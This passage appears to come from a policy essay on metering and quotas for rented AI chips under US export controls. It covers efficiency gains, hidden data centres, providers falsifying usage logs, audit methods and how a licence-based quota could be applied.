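### When the same model needs less computing

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take between 2.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. A single H100 could perform the smaller amount in about 80 days.

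Whether this ruins a quota depends on its purpose. If the government wants to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, the quota has to fall as methods improve, until it covers too many ordinary customers to administer. If the government only wants to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, the improvements matter less, because American developers use them too, with many more chips. Export controls mostly serve the second purpose, so the objection is less damaging to Kim's proposal than to a worldwide ban on dangerous models.

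A smaller requirement also makes it easier to avoid the system altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that known data centres can still be monitored as requirements fall, although this becomes more expensive, but that hidden ones eventually become impossible to find. They report that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A hidden site with 758 H100s would be far too small for satellites to detect reliably, and no quota would apply to it.

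### Who can see the records, and who can change them

Metering does not require anyone to read a customer's data, but usage records still reveal business secrets. A sudden rise in chip-hours may show that a company has started to train its next model. Some providers, such as Google, compete with their own customers in AI, so a shared register could give them valuable information about rivals. The register could reduce this risk by showing a provider only whether the customer has enough quota for the request, although the government would still see the totals.

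The need to trust the provider is a more serious problem. A customer that rents chips normally controls only its own software and cannot alter the provider's readings, but the provider controls the machines and writes the bills. A provider that wants to keep a forbidden customer can leave jobs out of the logs or, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay old readings from legitimate work.

Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that protects the readings and signs them before they leave the machine. An auditor's own probe would reduce that dependence, but someone would have to guard the probe too. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that could indicate whether a chip is busy even when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. These measurements show activity but do not replace a full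 account of who used what.

Until better hardware exists, an auditor can compare the logs with records the provider doesn't control, such as electricity bills. An H100 draws roughly one kilowatt, so if 2,000 chips reported as idle were in fact running, the site would use about two megawatts more than its logs implied. This comparison would expose large omissions, but another customer's work could easily hide a small one. Avellar and Grunewald admit that most of their methods require some trust in the company under review. That is easier to accept for Microsoft, which has a great deal to lose, than for a provider like Megaspeed.

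### Whose rules the software applies

Kim wants the United States and South Korea to set up a joint working group to agree on common standards for access logs and metering. The two countries would then test quotas in a few high-risk areas, such as training models for military use. Allies would get higher ceilings than other countries. This preference is unsurprising, since South Korean companies would benefit from it and the Korea Economic Institute distributes its work on behalf of a South Korean research institute. It is also reasonable, because the controls are meant to restrict rivals.

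Kim leaves open how high the quotas should be, what period they should cover and whether they should apply to projects or whole organisations. These choices would largely determine whether a quota restrained anyone. An annual limit for each project, for example, would do little to restrain a company that could register ten projects.

Involving only two countries is also not enough, because the largest known rentals to Chinese companies are in Japan and Southeast Asia. A Malaysian provider with American chips and a South Korean customer could receive instructions from three governments, and its software would have to follow one government's instructions when they conflicted.

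BIS could start without a treaty by writing quotas into the licences that the November rule already requires. If Datasection applied for permission to keep serving Tencent in Japan, BIS could approve the 15,000 chips on condition that Tencent used no more than 10^26 FLOP a year. That is about a quarter of what the chips can perform in a year at 40% utilisation. BIS could also require a live meter and access for an outside auditor. Datasection could refuse the terms and lose its access to new American chips, or accept them and try to renegotiate a contract that Tencent signed for much more computing. This would not work for a provider in Texas, because it needs no licence.
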